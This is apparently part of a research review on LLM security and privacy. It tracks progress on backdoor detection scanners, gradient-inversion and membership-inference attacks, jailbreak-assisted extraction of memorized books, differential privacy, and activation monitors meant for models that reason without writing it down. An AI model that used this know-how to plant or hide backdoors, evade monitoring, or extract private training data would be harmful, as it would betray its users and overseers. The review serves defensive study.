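Das and colleagues write that defenses against backdoors are still lacking in the black-box setting. Most research since then has assumed more access than a black-box setting allows.

An older technique, trigger inversion, searches for an input that forces a model to produce a suspicious output. It suits a classifier, which has a short list of possible answers, but a language model can produce almost any text, and the defender doesn't know which text the attacker chose. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, applied several such methods to language models. When the scoring required an exact match with the recovered output, every method scored zero on almost every model, so the researchers had to give credit for partial matches.

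BAIT, a newer scanner, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text if given its first token. It therefore tries each token in the vocabulary after a set of harmless prompts. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, so if they are all the same, the model is suspect. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities, which a company can withhold. It also can't find poisoning that has no fixed output, such as a general tendency to write insecure code. For that case, the 2026 paper proposes a black-box scan for vulnerabilities, which directly addresses the survey's gap, but only for code-writing models.

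Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models: their attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, they leak fragments of the poisoned training data, and part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorized text, looks for suspicious phrases, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the expected signs of a backdoor. It requires no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with a low rate of false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that for backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where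 the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step, sampling text from the model, on a backdoor with a vaguer trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the rest of the scanner, but a scanner that starts from leaked text can't do much if the model leaks almost none.

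Another approach is to detect the model's reaction when a trigger appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Features of their internal activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, some of these features did not control the behavior, so finding one doesn't necessarily let a defender turn off the backdoor. Such a monitor also needs access to the model's internals while it runs.

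*ToxScreen* (2026) now gives researchers a common test for backdoor defenses. It provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and scores each defense on whether it recovers the planted trigger. This partly meets the survey's recommendations for larger models and better measures, but the test assumes that the defender has the model's weights. A company can scan its own model before selling access to it, but its customers see only the outputs and have to trust the result.

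| Gap named in the survey | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests mostly on small models | Narrowed | Jailbreak tests cover leading models; poisoning from scratch stops at 13 billion parameters |
| Few agreed measures of success | Narrowed | Shared benchmarks exist, but jailbreak studies still set their own thresholds |
| Doubt whether chatbots other than ChatGPT are vulnerable | Closed | AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested |
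| Jailbreak defenses that keep models useful | Narrowed | Costs have fallen sharply, but experts still get through |
| Reliable defenses against prompt injection | Narrowed | CaMeL limits the damage but can't prevent every deception |
| Backdoors studied mainly in classification | Closed | Later experiments cover open-ended writing |
| Black-box detection of backdoors | Open | Most scanners need weights or output probabilities |

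## Which privacy gaps did it name, and have they been closed?

According to Das and colleagues, researchers had designed most privacy attacks and defenses for image models and had tried only a few on LLMs. Later experiments show that large models can repeat long passages of their training data, even when the company running them tries to prevent it. Researchers have found it much harder to tell whether a particular text was in the training data.

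### Gradient leakage

In federated learning, participants send their gradients to a central server. The server's operator can follow the agreed procedure and still try to reconstruct the private texts from those gradients.

TAG does this by repeated guessing. The attacker feeds random dummy text and labels into the shared model and computes the resulting gradient *g*′. They compare *g*′ with the participant's gradient *g*, adjust the dummy data to bring the two closer, and repeat. Das and colleagues give two measures of the distance: the sum of absolute differences, Σ|*g*′ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|, and the Euclidean distance, √Σ(*g*′ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)². Once the gradients nearly match, the dummy text is usually close to the private text. TAG recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens. LAMP, a later attack, recovered five times as many pairs of adjacent tokens as earlier methods, and Das and colleagues credit it as the first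 to work on batches of more than one text.

Both teams attacked small models, and the survey says only that their methods could "potentially" work on LLMs. Doubt was reasonable because a gradient averaged over a lot of text can fit many different guesses about what that text was.

DAGER, an attack from 2024, gets around this by testing tokens directly. It exploits what *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) calls the "rank-deficiency" of gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term contains the vector that represents that token. If a batch has 1,000 tokens and the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, these vectors span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions. The vector of a token that isn't in the batch will almost never fall inside that span, so the attacker can identify the batch's tokens by checking each token in the vocabulary. Larger models usually have wider layers,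 which by this argument makes the attack easier. DAGER also works when participants fine-tune only a small share of the parameters, a common way to save computation.

This kind of exact check needs exact gradients. *TIGER* (2026) points out that participants may round their gradients or add noise, which can defeat attacks that filter tokens one at a time. Its own method uses the distance between a token's vector and the span, and the paper warns that the real risk may be greater than the failure of older attacks under noise suggests. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) also concludes that researchers had underestimated the threat.

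Other recent attacks work under conditions that used to give participants some protection. *SOMP* (2026) separates the texts mixed together in one gradient, and reports its largest improvements on long texts and large batches. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) targets participants who train only adapters, small modules added to a model whose other parameters stay fixed.

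The survey also objects that attackers rarely have white-box access. This is true for commercial chatbots, whose users never see gradients. But researchers designed these attacks for federated learning, where the objection doesn't apply because participants, such as hospitals, routinely send their gradients to the server.

### Membership inference

Knowing that a text was in the training data can reveal something private, for example if the data came from one clinic's patients. The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text, which is the logarithm of the perplexity and measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on, so the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that any text below it was a training example, or "member". But a common legal notice has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on that particular copy.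 Das and colleagues note that ignoring how hard a text is to predict causes many false positives.

Shokri and colleagues introduced a more careful method, in which the attacker trains several "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data similar to the target's. Because the attacker chose that data, they know which examples each shadow model saw. They label the shadow models' outputs "in" for seen examples and "out" for unseen ones, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. They can then apply the classifier to the target's outputs.

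The survey contradicts itself about the access membership inference requires. It first says that an attacker can use only the model's outputs, without its parameters, but later says that the attack "fundamentally relies" on white-box access to the model and its training data. The first statement is correct, and the survey's description of shadow models supports it. However, training shadow models to imitate the target requires data resembling the target's and enough computing power, which is a serious obstacle when the target is an LLM.

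Early tests on LLMs used attacks that needed less computation and no such imitations. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that in controlled tests these attacks often did little better than guessing. Some other papers had reported much better results, but they treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack can do well on their tests by detecting recent names and events. The same objection applies to SaMIA, the survey's example of a black-box attack, because its developers tested it on WikiMIA, a dataset that divides texts by date.

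That left open whether the low-compute attacks were weak or the task was hard. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that needs much more compute in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on public web text. For each target model they used 128 reference models, which play the same role as shadow models. Some were trained on a given text and others were not, and the attack checks which group's losses on that text the target's loss fits better.

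They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models trained in a single pass over a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model.

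A score that close to 0.5 is of little use to an attacker. Suppose an attack flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members, which gives an AUC of 0.55. If the attacker has 10,000 texts and 100 of them were in the training data, the attack flags 55 of those 100 and 4,455 of the other 9,900. Only 1.2% of the flagged texts are members, compared with 1% of the whole collection.

An average can hide a few confident and correct guesses, so Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack scored highest for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance, so the attack found a real signal but was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. Repeating the training data makes a bigger difference. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to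 0.744. Companies often fine-tune on small private datasets and train on them several times, so the single-pass results offer them little reassurance.

Das, Amini and Wu asked how severe these attacks are for LLMs. For pre-training, the best available answer is that they are not very severe, but it comes from an experiment on models with at most a billion parameters. Nobody outside a large company could afford to repeat that experiment on a leading model.

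### Memorized text and personal details

In a PII leak, the attacker wants the text itself. The survey's main evidence comes from GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone able to query the model could get it to reproduce some training examples word for word. Lukas and colleagues later extracted up to ten times as much PII as the earlier TAB attack, and found that about 3% of PII sequences still leaked after training with differential privacy.

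Das and colleagues rate the impact of Carlini's attack as "low", as they do for four of the five attacks in this class. They list as limitations that the attack recovered very little PII and might not work on newer models such as GPT-4. Newer and larger models have turned out to memorize a great deal, though the caution about them was reasonable.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, moving a window through each book to find which passages a model could reproduce. The amount memorized varied widely between models and books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

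Companies that sell access to a model can add refusals and filters, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, using a jailbreak if it refused. They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

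Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the four models date from 2025. Famous books are also easier to extract than private phone numbers, because they are copied and quoted all over the internet, while a phone number may appear only once. The two studies are evidence that extraction isn't limited to GPT-2, but they don't measure how often current models reveal personal details.

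Membership inference doesn't fill that gap either. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members of the training data that their attack had correctly identified, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A company that tests its model only for membership inference or only for extraction could therefore miss the other risk.

The survey is confusing about defenses. It says that no efficient defense exists against KART or ProPILE, but a page earlier it says that differential privacy can "efficiently mitigate" KART and that filtering PII out of the training data may help against ProPILE. Its table of attacks lists mitigations for both. According to the same table, nobody had measured the effect of differential privacy on KART, so the most charitable reading is that defenses had been proposed but not tested. "Defense" is also an odd word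 here, since KART is a framework for describing what an attacker knows and wants, and ProPILE is a tool for assessing leaks.

The survey explains the limits of filtering well. Software can search for text formatted like an email address, but it will miss some personal details, and removing too much makes the data less useful. Deleting duplicate documents reduces memorization but may leave a number that appears several times within one document. Fine-tuning can also bring back PII that a model seemed to have forgotten. One leak the survey cites, which exposed ChatGPT users' conversation histories and payment information in March 2023, came from an ordinary software bug, so no change to the training data would have prevented it.

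### Differential privacy

Das and colleagues recommend differential privacy against all three classes of privacy attack. It is a property of the training procedure *M*. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

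The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for every example in the batch and clips it, multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) so that its length never exceeds a limit *C*. They then sum the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to *C*, divide by the batch size and update the model. Clipping limits how much any one example can affect the update, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

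The same steps also suppress rare but harmless information, which makes the model less useful. The survey stresses this loss several times, although one passage calls it small. When version 2 appeared, there was little evidence about how much usefulness an LLM loses when the whole model is trained this way.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training update used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, because larger batches reduce the relative effect of the noise that differential privacy adds. The team then gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued them correctly. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential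 privacy had memorized some text.

Privacy protection substantially reduced VaultGemma's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.24, against 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, which Google treats as its ordinary counterpart. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.09 against Gemma 3 1B's 61.04. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 scored higher, at 47.91. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma's overall usefulness at the level of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe rather than from its privacy protection.

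Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the loss includes factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen, and had it write articles on the same topics. For AI topics, the share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. Fine-tuning at ε = 8, the strictest privacy setting, therefore brought no improvement. The drop at ε = 16 was statistically significant for science articles but not for AI topics. VaultGemma was also less factual than the ordinary Gemma models they tested.

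Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model tends to make false statements about facts it hasn't learned rather than leave them out, probably because the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens. This is a particular problem in medicine, where both privacy and accuracy matter most.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a detail that appears in *k* sequences, the proven limit on leakage weakens to about exp(*k*ε). With ε = 2, that is about 7.4 for one sequence and 1.2 million for seven, which is almost no guarantee, though actual leakage may be far lower. Repetition may also help explain why 3% of PII leaked in the experiment by Lukas and colleagues, where the guarantee covered single sentences.

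The protection also depends on who adds the noise. In ordinary DP-SGD, the developer sees the exact gradients and adds noise afterwards, which protects the training data from people who later use the model. To protect their data from a server that inspects their gradients, participants in federated learning have to add noise before sending them. Each participant then needs more noise because there are no other gradients to help hide theirs. The survey doesn't discuss this difference when it recommends the technique against gradient leakage.

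### Explanations for defenders and attackers

The survey describes how explainable AI can help both defenders and attackers. If an explanation traces a harmful answer to a single odd word, a defender has probably found a backdoor trigger. But someone copying a model can use the same explanations to train the copy to match the original's reasons as well as its answers. Das and colleagues left open how serious such risks are for LLMs.

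Recent work at the large AI companies has mostly concerned defense. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, with more emphasis on work likely to bring benefits within 18 months.

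One of his reasons is that developers now monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which may stop working as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. The linear probe in its newer jailbreak defense is a simple example.

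A monitor can use a model's internals without showing them to anyone outside the company, so an attacker who sees only the chatbot's answers gains little from it. This partly avoids the conflict the survey describes, but the conflict remains for companies that give explanations to their customers and for open models, whose internals anyone can study.

| Gap named in the survey | Status | Main reason |
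|---|---|---|
| Gradient leakage shown only on small models | Narrowed | Newer attacks target LLM training and cope with larger batches, but still need gradients |
| Severity of membership inference for LLMs | Narrowed | Strong attacks stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in typical training, on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
| Extraction tested mainly on older models | Narrowed | Researchers have extracted books from commercial models, but rates for personal details remain unclear |
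| Privacy defenses built for LLMs | Narrowed | VaultGemma has a formal guarantee, but only for single sequences |
| Privacy without a large loss of usefulness | Open | VaultGemma performs like a model from years earlier, and private training increases false statements |
| Whether explanations help attackers of LLMs | Open | Recent work has concentrated on monitoring by developers |
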